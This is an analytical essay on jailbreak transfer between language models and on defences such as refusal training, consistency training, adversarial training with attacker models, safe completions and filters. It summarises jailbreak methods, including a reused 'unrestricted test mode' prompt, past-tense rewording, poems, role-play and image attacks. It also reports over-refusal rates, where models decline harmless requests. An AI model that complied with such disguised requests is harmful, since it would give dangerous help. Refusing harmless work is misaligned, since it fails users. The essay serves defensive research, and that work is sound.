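| Public jailbreak | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% |
| 20 poems | Handwritten | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% |
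| 20 poems | Handwritten | Grok 4 | 35% |
| 20 poems | Handwritten | GPT-5 | 10% |

The *ICON* figures cover only prompts that had already succeeded on the source model. If an attack succeeds on the source for 60% of requests, and 95.9% of those prompts also work on the target, the attacker gets answers from the target to about 58% of the original requests. The figures for the strings and the poems cover every request, which is a harder test.

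A high transfer rate can also mean that the target is easy to attack. Let *S* stand for success on the source and *T* for success on the target. To show that the two are connected, researchers need to compare

$$P(T\mid S)\quad\text{with}\quad P(T\mid \text{not } S)$$

If a target model answers 90% of disguised requests, whether or not they worked on the source model, the transfer rate will be 90% even if the two models share no particular weakness. GPT-4o was an old model by January 2026, and much simpler rewording had already got past its refusals. The 95.9% may therefore be better evidence that GPT-4o is vulnerable than that it shares a weakness with Claude 4.5. *ICON* attributes its high rates to a bias towards authority that language models share, and the lower rate on Qwen-max to that model's safety filtering. Both explanations are possible, but the transfer rates alone can't establish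 either.

The poems are better for comparing companies, since every model received the same ones. Each poem counts for five percentage points, so GPT-5 and Grok 4 differ by only about five poems. The gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-5 Nano, a smaller version of GPT-5, never complied, and Futurism reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 also refused more often than larger Claude models. The small models may have been safer, or they may have failed to understand the requests in the poems, as weaker models often do with coded requests.

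The DeepSeek result is the clearest case of the same text working on a different model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request in the test. The old jailbreak, which pretends that the model is in an unrestricted test mode, then succeeded every time, on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Reusing it took about 15 minutes. Struppek and colleagues also developed two new attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes and each had a 99.6% success rate. They conclude that DeepSeek's safety updates, if there were any, had not dealt with a publicly known weakness.

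However, both models come from the same developer, which probably reused much of its training data, so the test can't show whether the same text would work on another company's model. It does show that old jailbreaks can still work after a model is replaced with a more capable one.

### Why pictures transferred so badly

A vision-language model reads pictures as well as text. An attacker with access to the model's parameters can use gradients to adjust a picture until the model answers the harmful requests that come with it. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether such pictures also work on other models. They had reason to expect that they would, because Zou and colleagues had reported in 2023 that text strings computed on open-weight models also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard.

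In tests on more than 40 open-weight models, researchers made pictures designed to get past a model's refusals. Every picture defeated the model it was made for across many different requests, which makes it a universal jailbreak, but it had little or no effect on any other model. This held even when the two models shared an image reader or started from the same language model, and whether or not the language model had gone through safety training. The researchers could also make one picture that defeated eight models at once, with about as many rounds of adjustment as defeating one took, but that picture still failed on every model outside the group.

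Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the picture on models almost identical to the attacked one. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and helpful the answers were, and the attacked model scored about 87.5%. On three other models that had started from the same parameters and differed only in having some extra training data, the picture raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Further training of the attacked model also weakened the attack. After three passes through the training data instead of one, the model scored about 40%, not far above its score of about 30% without an attack. The picture did not transfer at all to a model whose training differed only in an extra first stage for the connector.

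Requests transferred well to the target only when the researchers attacked eight near-copies of it together, and even then they failed on the model with the extra training stage. Outsiders can't use this method on GPT-4o or any other closed model because they don't have eight near-copies of it.

Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim to know why the pictures transferred so badly, and they stress that they have not ruled out picture attacks that transfer. One plausible reason is that all models that can process English must interpret a sentence in roughly the same way, but nothing makes them respond alike to a faint pattern of pixels. The strings of odd characters are more like the pixels in this respect. This explanation would also fit *PAST2HARM* (2026), which tested models that generate pictures from written prompts and found that reworded prompts succeeded more than 50% of the time on a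 model they had not been developed against. So the presence of pictures doesn't itself prevent transfer. An attack seems more likely to transfer if it works through the meaning of the words, although the poems show that even then transfer is far from reliable.

### The same technique after adaptation

Techniques work across more models than exact prompts do. Past-tense questions, reworded for each attempt, got past refusals in models from five companies, and Constantin reports that gradual steering worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The seven principles of persuasion raised compliance in models from three companies. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) warned of two methods, one using an imaginary scenario, that affected several AI services.

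Results like these are easy to overstate, because "the same technique" can mean almost anything. If all requests framed as fiction count as one technique, it will probably work on nearly every model, given enough attempts. Finding that a technique works on several models is useful only when someone also measures how much it has to be adapted for each one.

The UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every leading model it tested, Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's testing. Getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful material. Over six months, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models. Scores on general capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and Davies credits the improvements to engineering work on safety, not to greater intelligence. The testers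 may have exploited a different weakness in each model, so their success doesn't show that the same request would defeat them all.

#### Learning on one model and attacking another

Shukla and colleagues also tested whether their software could learn on one open-weight model which published jailbreaks to favour, then apply that to another. After learning on Google's Gemma 3 12B, it succeeded on 87% of requests to Gemma 3 27B, only about two points less than when it learned on the 27B model itself. After learning on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, its success rates on five smaller models from Google and DeepSeek were 83% to 91%.

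Transfer accounts for only part of these high rates, because the 15 models in the study answered an average of about 44% of the requests with no jailbreak. One jailbreak was among the best on average but succeeded on only 6% of requests to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, while software that learned on that model reached 49%. In a small trial on Grok, a closed model, preferences learned on Llama 3.1 8B gave a success rate of 21%, but results varied considerably with the settings and even the time of day. The preferences evidently carry over between many open-weight models, but the Grok trial is weak evidence that they carry over to closed ones.

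#### Claims about every leading model

In *Enriching Uranium With Dr. Cuddy*, Tangermann reports on HiddenLayer, an AI security company that sells protection against jailbreaks. The company says it has found a method that gets past the safeguards of all major frontier models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7. Tangermann is slightly more cautious, writing that it can dupe "nearly every" major model. The method combines role-play with a technique the company developed. The claim is hard to interpret without a success rate for each model, because getting past a model's safeguards could mean succeeding once or hundreds of times.

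In July 2026 there was a similar claim, not yet independently confirmed, that an unpublished jailbreak worked on all the leading models. Keeping such a prompt private is sensible, but outsiders then can't check how often it works, on which requests or on which versions.

At the end of the same month, FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which tested the same attacks under the same conditions on four leading models of the time. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, built software that recombined the parts into new attacks, and ran several hundred thousand prompts. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find one.

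| Target model | Reliable jailbreaks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Hundreds, counting both Grok and Gemini | $58 for one that covers every subject area |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hundreds, counting both Grok and Gemini | Less than $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found | More than $14,000 |

If a single known technique, or a simple combination, had worked on all the leading models that July, this search should have had a good chance of finding it. The result makes the claim of an unpublished jailbreak for every model more surprising but doesn't refute it, because the software could easily have missed a new idea. FAR.AI left some attacks out and reports that human expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. A model with no universal jailbreak may still answer some individual harmful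 requests.

The leaderboard is weaker evidence about refusal training, because the tests cover all the safeguards around each model, including filters. It's also possible that few jailbreaks worked on both Grok and Gemini. FAR.AI's announcement doesn't include that number, which would directly measure transfer between the two models.

### Predicting which jailbreaks will transfer

Angell and colleagues tried to predict transfers as well as count them. They tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Applying 33 jailbreak strategies to each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests gave 10,329 adversarial inputs. Each model answered every input ten times, for about two million answers in all. Each model can be the source of a transfer and any of the other 19 the target, so there are 380 ordered pairs.

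#### Strength on the source model

GPT-4o mini judged each answer on a scale from 0 to 1, using the StrongREJECT instructions. The strength of a jailbreak on a model *M* is the average of its ten scores:

$$\mu(\tilde p,M)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\text{Judge}(p,r_j)$$

Here *p* is the original request, *p̃* is the disguised version, and each *r<sub>j</sub>* is one of the model's answers. Success on the target depends instead on the best of its ten scores, with a threshold of 0.5. Suppose five answers score 0.9 and the other five are refusals, which score 0. The strength is then 0.45, but the best score is 0.9, so the jailbreak counts as a success.

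#### Similarity between models

To compare the models' internal representations, the researchers gave each one 10,000 harmless prompts. They recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, about 80% of the way through the model's layers. For every prompt, they then found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. Two models are similar if they tend to put the same prompts close together. If *G<sub>A</sub>* is the set of all links from a prompt to one of its neighbours in model A, and *G<sub>B</sub>* is the same for model B, then

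$$\text{similarity}=\frac{|G_A\cap G_B|}{|G_A\cup G_B|}$$

This is the number of links that both models have, divided by the number that at least one of them has. A small example has four prompts, with one neighbour for each instead of 100:

| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model A | Nearest neighbour in model B |
|---|---|---|
| How do I bake bread? | Cake | Cake |
| How do I bake a cake? | Bread | Bread |
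| How do I file a tax return? | Mortgage | Mortgage |
| How do I get a mortgage? | Tax return | Cake |

The two models share three links, and each has one link that the other lacks. That makes five different links, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. The models share three-quarters of their neighbours, but the score is lower because each mismatch adds two links to the total. Angell and colleagues rarely saw a similarity above 0.5, which is the score when two models share two-thirds of their neighbours.

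This measure uses only harmless prompts, so it doesn't just reflect whether two models refuse the same requests. It depends only on which prompts are neighbours, so it can compare models whose lists of activations differ in length.

#### From strength to a prediction

For each pair of models, the researchers measured how well a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target. They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen jailbreak that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction.

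Suppose three jailbreaks succeed on the target, and their strengths on the source were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Two others fail, and their strengths were 0.4 and 0.1. In five of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, the success had the higher strength. The exception is the pair 0.3 and 0.4. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

Pairs of highly similar models never had a low AUROC. Less similar pairs varied, and in some of them a jailbreak's strength on the source model still predicted transfer well. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the AUROC rose more consistently with similarity. Angell and colleagues also made some pairs of models more similar through further training, and jailbreaks then transferred between them more often.

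#### What the AUROC leaves out

The AUROC measures how well a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicts whether it works on the target, not how many jailbreaks work. If half of the jailbreaks succeed on the source and only 1% succeed on the target, the AUROC could still be 1, as long as that 1% were the strongest on the source. An attacker who picked at random from the half that worked on the source would nearly always fail on the target. A high AUROC therefore means that the two models are relatively weak against the same jailbreaks, even if one model resists almost all of them.

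The trend is also based on less data than 380 pairs suggests, because the study averaged the two directions for each pair, leaving 190 different values. Of these, 57 compare models from the same family. Only six of the models have at least 14 billion parameters, so the tighter trend among large models comes from 15 pairs. The study took its measurements 80% of the way through the layers because that depth predicted transfer best, which probably makes the relation look a little stronger than it would on new models. None of the 20 models is closed or dates from after 2024.

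### Shared representations or shared training?

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks succeed because they exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not merely because safety training fails to generalise. They connect this with the "platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that models with different training data and purposes come to represent the world in similar ways. Other papers, such as *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026), infer shared weaknesses directly from transfer between models, although transfer could have several other causes.

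Shared pretraining data could explain both the similarity between models and the transfer of requests. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models learn the same codes, languages and conventions of fiction, and probably develop similar representations as well. Similarity would then predict transfer without causing it. This explanation is especially plausible for the 57 pairs of models from the same family.

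Similar refusal data could also make jailbreaks transfer between models. If every developer trains mainly on direct requests in plain English, their models will all have much the same gaps. Some developers also train on answers from another company's model. Wang and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o to write the helpful answers in their training set. A similarity measure that uses only harmless prompts would capture little of this overlap in refusal training, so the overlap could help explain why jailbreaks also transferred well between some pairs of models with low similarity.

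Some of the agreement may come from the requests, the strategies or the judge rather than from the models' weaknesses. A few of the 313 requests are probably milder than others, and most models will answer those more readily whichever strategy is used. Some of the 33 strategies may hardly work on any model. Both would make the jailbreaks rank similarly on unrelated models and raise the AUROC. The same judge also scored all the answers, so if it overrated answers to a particular kind of prompt, it would have done so for both the source and the target. A fairer test would check whether a jailbreak's strength on the source predicts its success on the target better than its average success on all the other models does.

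The best evidence for the researchers' conclusion is that transfer increased when they made the models more similar through further training, which these alternatives don't easily explain. But further training can also change which jailbreaks are strong on the source model, and the transfer measure counts only strong ones. The experiment covers three pairs of models, and it would be more convincing with a control in which the source model received as much further training without becoming more like the target.

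The picture attacks failed to transfer even though many of the models had started from the same language model. Similar representations of text are evidently not enough to make every kind of attack transfer. Angell and colleagues don't claim that they are, since they tested only text.

The explanations may also conflict less than they seem to. In Wang and colleagues' plots of internal activity, disguised harmful requests lay among the harmless ones, away from the direct requests that the model had learned to refuse. If a disguised request falls there in two models, and neither developer's refusal data covers that area, both models will probably answer it. Whether a model refuses would then depend on both where its representations place the request and whether its safety training covers that area. On this view, Angell and colleagues are right that gaps in safety training aren't the whole explanation.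 But their evidence doesn't show that the representations themselves are flawed, because broader safety training might produce refusals without changing the representations much.

An experiment could separate the two by varying the starting model and the refusal data independently:

| | Same refusal data | Different refusal data |
|---|---|---|
| **Same starting model** | Both explanations predict transfer | Transfer if representations matter more |
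| **Different starting models** | Transfer if refusal data matters more | Both explanations predict little transfer |

Researchers could do this by taking open-weight models that have had no chat training and adding the refusal training themselves, so that they know exactly what each model was trained on. The bottom row would be harder to arrange because the starting models would need to have been trained on different text, and most developers start with text from the same internet.

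## Does training on known attacks protect against new ones?

Once a developer knows about a jailbreak, the obvious fix is to collect examples of it, pair them with refusals and train the model further on them. This can work very well against that jailbreak. Whether it helps against others depends on what the model learns from the examples, and developers have tried several ways to make what it learns generalize.

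### Retraining a model on the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of refusing harmful requests written in the past tense. They took half of their 100 harmful requests, generated 394 past-tense versions, and paired each with the same short refusal. They added ordinary conversations so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything. Then they tested it on the other 50 requests, with 20 past-tense rewordings of each. They measured over-refusal with 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

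| Refusals in the training mix | Ordinary conversations (calculated) | Past-tense success, GPT-4 judge | Past-tense success, Llama judge | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | | 74% | 47% | 3% |
| 2% | about 19,300 | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| 5% | about 7,500 | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | about 3,500 | 2% | 0% | 32% |
| 30% | about 900 | 0% | 0% | 61% |

Every mix contained the same 394 refusals, so the percentages in the first column differ only because the number of ordinary conversations changed. The refusals make the model more likely to decline questions on dangerous subjects, and the ordinary conversations make it more likely to answer. With 19,300 ordinary conversations, the model still answered nearly all the harmless requests, but some harmful ones also got through. With 7,500, no attack succeeded, but the model refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests. Raising the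 share of refusals above 5% gained nothing, and the 2% in the fourth row is a single request out of 50.

Which mix is better depends on who uses the model. If the model receives 1,000 harmless requests on sensitive subjects for every ten attacks of this kind, it would stop about two more attacks with the 5% mix than with the 2% mix, but it would also refuse 160 more harmless requests. A developer might accept that for questions about nerve agents but not for questions about tax. Andriushchenko and Flammarion consider the 2% mix a fairly good trade-off because Llama 3 8B did worse on both measures (27% attack success and 19% over-refusal). They also expect more training data to improve the results.

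The 74% for the original model seems to come from all 100 requests, because the 47% beside it would be 23.5 requests out of 50. The researchers split the requests at random, so this probably makes little difference.

The experiment shows that a developer can close this particular gap with only a few hundred examples. It is much weaker evidence of general robustness, because the test requests were new but used the same past-tense disguise as the training examples. A model that had only learned to refuse questions about how people did dangerous things in the past would get a perfect score. The harmless requests matched the harmful ones in topic but not in tense, so they don't measure how often the retrained model would wrongly refuse a history student's questions about the past. The published results also don't cover any other disguise, not even the future tense.

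### Does the protection spread to similar disguises?

In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) tested whether protection against one disguise extends to closely related ones. In their attack, the harmful request is an unfinished sentence, which the model tends to complete. They compared nine kinds of ending on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The models often finished the sentence with harmful material and refused only afterwards, perhaps because a refusal would be ungrammatical mid-sentence.

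The researchers then fine-tuned a Llama model to break off and refuse at once. They trained it on three kinds of ending and tested it on all nine. The model clearly improved on only one of the three it had trained on, and it improved on one of the other six. The researchers write that it became more vulnerable to most of the rest, although their chart's caption calls the changes marginal, with several for the worse. Either way, the training gave almost no protection against disguises that differed from the examples by a few words. It also reduced attack success more on complete requests than on the incomplete ones it was meant for.

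Kim and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts. The ending that improved has distinctive wording, which a model can learn to treat as a warning sign. Most of the others consist of phrases that are very common in harmless text, so they make poor warning signs. Wang and colleagues give a very similar explanation for why plain refusals teach models so little about disguised requests.

With a small Qwen model, the same training made refusals come earlier, but it also lowered the quality of the text and raised the attack success rate. Qwen models often handle a harmful request by reinterpreting it as a safe one, and the researchers think that training the model to refuse bluntly disrupted this behavior.

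These results come from small models and a fine-tuning method that adjusts relatively few parameters, and a large developer could train more thoroughly. The researchers also counted an attack as successful if the judge gave the answer any harmfulness score above zero. Still, the experiment tests something the past-tense experiment left out, and the result is discouraging.

### Teaching the model to ignore the disguise

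Training on known attacks may fail against new ones because it teaches the model to recognise each disguise. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind instead trained models to respond to a disguised request as they would to the plain one. The researchers tried two versions of this approach.

In the first, the model answers the plain request, and the researchers then train it to give that same answer to the disguised request. The model supplies its own training data, so nobody has to write refusals or update them when the rules change. The second version works on the model's internal activations. It minimises

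$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\|h_{t,l}(p_{\text{disguised}})-h^{0}_{t,l}(p_{\text{plain}})\right\|^{2}\right]$$

where *h<sub>t,l</sub>* is the activation at position *t* in the text and layer *l* of the model, and *h*<sup>0</sup> is the same quantity before this training began. The average covers only the final stretch of text that the two versions of the request share.

For training, the researchers disguised HarmBench requests in several ways, such as using role-play, adding text before or after the request, and burying it in a long list of harmless ones. They kept only the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned off, averaged over two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

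| What the training matches | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Answers | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

On ClearHarm, one of the two harmful sets, matching answers reduced the success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model again refused more harmless requests. Matching activations had virtually no effect on harmless requests, so the original model must have answered close to 88% of them, and matching answers lowered that by about 13 percentage points. The size of the drop is uncertain because the harmless sets have only 191 requests between them. The researchers did not try to prevent the drop and expect that adding harmless examples would help, as it did with the past tense. They also found training settings that protected the model less but reduced its helpfulness less.

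#### Did it work on unseen jailbreaks?

Irpan and colleagues tested the models on a mixture of jailbreaks from the training data and jailbreaks that were not in it. The 2.9% attack success rate combines the two, but the rate for unseen jailbreaks alone can't have been more than 2.9% divided by the share of test prompts that used them. That is 5.8% if half the prompts used unseen jailbreaks and 11.6% if a quarter did. Unless the unseen jailbreaks were a very small part of the test or hardly worked on the original model, some of the protection must have extended to them.

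This is a better result than Kim and colleagues got, but the tests were easier in that they used fixed prompts, so nobody was looking for new weaknesses in the retrained model. An unseen jailbreak may also be much like one seen in training, for example if both use role-play.

There is also some evidence that the model did not learn to recognize the underlying request in a disguised prompt. In a related experiment on flattery, training a smaller model to give matching answers to two versions of a prompt pushed its activations for them further apart. A model can evidently learn to give the same answer while processing the two prompts differently. If this is also true of jailbreaks, the model could be learning a separate mechanism for refusing each group of disguises.

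Consistency training also assumes that the disguise doesn't change the right answer. That is reasonable for a string of odd characters, but not always for a question in the past tense. "How do people make counterfeit money?" and "How did people make counterfeit money in the 1800s?" can require different answers. The method also can't stop a model from answering harmful requests that it already answers when asked plainly, because it only extends the model's existing behaviour to more prompts.

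### Training against an attacker

In adversarial training, the developer runs an attack on the model during training and uses the successful attempts as new examples. As the model improves, the attack has to find different weaknesses. The aim is usually written as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} L_{\theta}(a(x))\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *x* for a harmful request, and *a*(*x*) for the request after an attacker has altered it. The loss *L* is high when the model gives harmful help. The attacker picks the alteration that makes the loss highest, and training adjusts the parameters to lower that loss.

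The set 𝒜 contains the alterations that the attacker may use. Even a perfect solution guarantees protection only against alterations in that set. Real solutions are imperfect because no search covers all possible text, so training uses the worst alteration that the attack found.

Training against one kind of attack left R2D2 vulnerable to another. Its developers followed the recipe for Zephyr, a small open-weight chat model, and added adversarial training against an attack that appends a string of odd characters to the request. R2D2 resisted that attack better than earlier defences did, but its adversarial training had not included reworded requests. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion put requests into the past tense, the attack success rate was 98% with GPT-4 as the judge and 56% with Llama as the judge. With the future tense, the rates were 94% and 65%.

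Adversarial training does not fully explain these rates. R2D2 also answered 23% of direct requests, compared with 0% to 6% for the other models in the study, so it was already weak at refusing ordinary requests. Testing the same model without adversarial training would show whether the training helped a little against past-tense requests, made no difference or did harm.

#### A wider set of attacks

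A developer can enlarge 𝒜 by using an attacker that writes ordinary language. This is part of the reason OpenAI built GPT-Red, the attacker model it trained on a very large scale. Wallace and colleagues argue that earlier adversarial training relied on collections of attacks that were too small, so models overfitted to the patterns in them and stayed vulnerable to attackers who adapt. In their method, the attacker and the defending models train together:

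1. The training program selects a task, a defending model and a place where the attack may appear, such as one search result.
2. The attacker tries out ideas on the defending model and submits its best attack.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that change anything a real attacker couldn't reach.
4. The defending model carries on with its task, with the attack in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works. The defending model earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.

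The requirement to finish the task, like the ordinary conversations in the past-tense experiment, discourages the model from refusing everything. Without it, a defending model could earn full reward by refusing every request. Training both sides together also helps keep the attacks varied, because an attacker facing a fixed opponent can keep repeating whatever worked last time.

OpenAI has trained every production model since GPT-5.2 against increasingly strong attackers of this kind. For most of that time, the main target was prompt injection. These attacks have a definite goal, such as leaking a file, so a program can often check whether they succeeded. Harmful requests are harder to train on because a judge has to decide whether the answer gives real help, and attackers learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

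### Reasoning about the rules

All these methods teach by example. OpenAI's o-series models also learn the text of the safety rules and reason about them before they answer. In principle, this should help with unfamiliar requests. A rule against helping people make weapons applies in any language, tense or code, and a model that has learned the rule can infer this even if no training example looked like the request.

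Reasoning can also act as a filter on the model's answer, because, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out, there is a natural break between the two. A model without this break often has to commit to complying or refusing in its first few words.

But the past-tense results for the o1 models showed that a model can know a rule and still misapply it. Rules about dangerous knowledge need exceptions for history, journalism and education, and attackers can write requests that appear to fit them. Reasoning seems to improve generalisation considerably, judging by the better results for o3 and for Safety Reasoning with Guidelines, but it also gives attackers a new way in, through the model's judgement about borderline cases.

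### Limiting the answer instead of refusing

Refusal training teaches a model to choose between helping and declining. OpenAI's newer models also learn to give safe completions, which help as far as the rules allow and leave out the dangerous part. If someone asks how restaurant owners used to deceive health inspectors, a safe completion might describe the scandals that led to stricter inspections but omit the tricks that still work.

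A request for a poison recipe can be worded in countless ways, but the usable recipes all contain much the same information, so a model that has learned to withhold that information may not need to recognise every disguised request. Safe completions also suit ambiguous requests better, because they don't require working out whether the person asking is a student or a criminal.

This approach still requires the model to recognise that what it is about to write is dangerous, which is harder if the answer is in code or if the attacker collects it in harmless-looking pieces. A partial answer can also reveal more than the developer intended, and a judge that checks only for refusals can't measure that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore reports the share of responses and actions that the company's policies allow, whether or not the model refused.

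On difficult conversations drawn from real use, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. On OpenAI's biology test, the share of safe answers to the most serious requests rose from 94.3% to 99.8%, but the share of harmless requests that the model refused also rose, from 1.1% to 2.2%. That is a far better trade-off than any in the past-tense experiment, though the test sets are too different for an exact comparison. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as high-risk, which confines some of the over-refusal to a small group.

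### GPT-6 Astra's jailbreak scores

OpenAI tested Astra against two kinds of jailbreak, both times without the filters used in the finished product. The first test uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, which attacker models, including GPT-Red, wrote to jailbreak earlier GPT models. The table shows how often each model refused to give unsafe help.

| Subject | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
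|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The way OpenAI built the test exaggerates the very large gap between Astra and its predecessors. Suppose two models are equally robust, and each fails on its own random 10% of a large pool of disguised requests. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second about 90%. OpenAI acknowledges that it expected the older models to score low for this reason, and that the scores don't reflect how those models behave in normal use.

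Comparisons within the GPT-6 family are fairer because Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all had the advantage of facing attacks designed for older models. Astra did better than the other two on every subject, so that advantage alone doesn't explain its scores. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a general tendency to refuse.

The older models' scores also show that ordinary refusal tests are a poor measure of resistance to jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol answered safely 94.3% of the time on the most serious requests in OpenAI's biology test, but only 10.3% of the time on the severe biology jailbreaks. OpenAI had used GPT-Red in training that model, mainly against prompt injection. That training evidently didn't close the gap for harmful requests, although the 10.3% would have been higher if the prompts had been selected neutrally.

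#### Held-out attackers

Half of the prompts for each subject came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had not used in Astra's training. OpenAI's scores combine the two halves, but they still set a minimum for how often Astra refused the unfamiliar prompts. In cybersecurity, Astra failed on 8.5% of all the prompts. If every failure came from the unfamiliar attacker, Astra still refused 83% of that attacker's prompts. By the same reasoning, the minimum for severe biology requests is 96.4%. Astra's training therefore carried over to at least one attacker that it had not trained against.

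OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) credits new training techniques for the cybersecurity result but doesn't describe them, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra learned a more general rule or trained on so many attacks that few remained unfamiliar.

#### Attackers that adapt

In the second test, the attackers talk with Astra over several turns and adapt their approach to its replies. Scores depend on how much the answers would help someone do harm. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attacker's attempts, however many there are. A model that fails 1% of the time would have only about a 37% chance of passing 100 independent attempts. This standard is much more demanding than the average score in the first test, and better reflects the risk from a persistent attacker.

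Astra did better than earlier models here too, but its worst-case results were far from perfect. OpenAI sees the improvement as promising evidence of generalisation, because these attackers were quite different from the ones it used in training. This is probably the best evidence in the system card that training protects against new attacks, since the attackers could respond to Astra itself instead of reusing prompts that had defeated older models.

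Anthropic's models show a similar difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful aims. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed that it was. Fixed disguises had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that kept revising the request. Conley and Chang likewise found that failures on single messages were concentrated in a few methods. Targeted training may be able to fix these failures, but every model they tested still failed sometimes over several turns.

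### Attacks that nobody has invented yet

A test set can include new requests, new wording and even prompts from new attackers, but all its prompts use methods that existed when it was built. The margins of error around Astra's scores, mostly between one and three percentage points, cover only the uncertainty about more prompts of the same kind, not the possibility of a method that none of the attackers thought of.

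A test made only of the well-known strings of odd characters would have made GPT-4o look almost perfectly robust. However many strings it included, the test would not have revealed the model's weakness to requests rephrased in the past tense.

Testing a model against an attacker held out of its training is a reasonable substitute for testing it against a new method, but only if that attacker's methods differ from those used in training. Two attacker models from the same company may have been trained on the same papers and the same human testers' work, and may therefore attack in similar ways. A stricter test would leave a model unchanged and use only methods published after its training ended. Researchers ran this test on GPT-4o more or less by accident, because its snapshots stayed available for so long. Developers now retrain or replace their models within months, which is good for users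 but leaves little time for such a test.

OpenAI's own search for jailbreaks comes closest to testing whether Astra's training protects it against new attacks. The company tested the model together with its filters, and the testers could read Astra's private reasoning and the policies behind its safeguards, which ordinary attackers cannot. Astra did no worse than before on old jailbreaks, and previously reported cybersecurity jailbreaks did not produce a working exploit that met the test's standard. But when the testers looked for new methods, they found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI had to add further protections.

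## What do filters and other safeguards around the model add?

No developer has trained a model to refuse every disguised request, so companies add other safeguards to catch the ones the model doesn't refuse. GPT-4o had relatively little of this protection, mainly a moderation classifier that could block its speech. The leading closed models now have much more, at least for subjects such as biological weapons.

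### From the request to the training data

A developer can use a classifier to check each request before the model answers and block it if it looks dangerous. Blocking a request this way takes little computation because the model doesn't have to write anything, but the classifier must predict what the answer would contain. For example, a question about how people once made a weapon could lead to a historical account or to instructions for making the weapon.

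Screening the answer avoids having to predict from the request whether the answer will be harmful. A classifier can check the answer as the model writes it and cut it off partway. This makes up for a weakness in refusal training, which mostly affects the first few words of an answer.

Account monitoring tracks a person's behaviour over many conversations. Most attackers need repeated attempts, which leave a record of blocked requests. The developer can then ban their accounts or apply narrower limits, such as GPT-6 Astra's stricter refusals for high-risk users.

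Bans need some care because classifiers make mistakes. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 2,000. Someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests then has about a 39% chance of at least one false flag, so a developer who banned people after a single flag would lose many innocent users. Waiting for ten flags would prevent almost all of these wrongful bans if the mistakes were random, but a working chemist will trigger far more false flags than most people.

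All of these safeguards are meant to block dangerous help that the model could otherwise give. A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model is less able to give such help however someone asks.

### Do the layers fail together?

For a harmful answer to reach the user, the model must fail to refuse and the filter must fail to block it:

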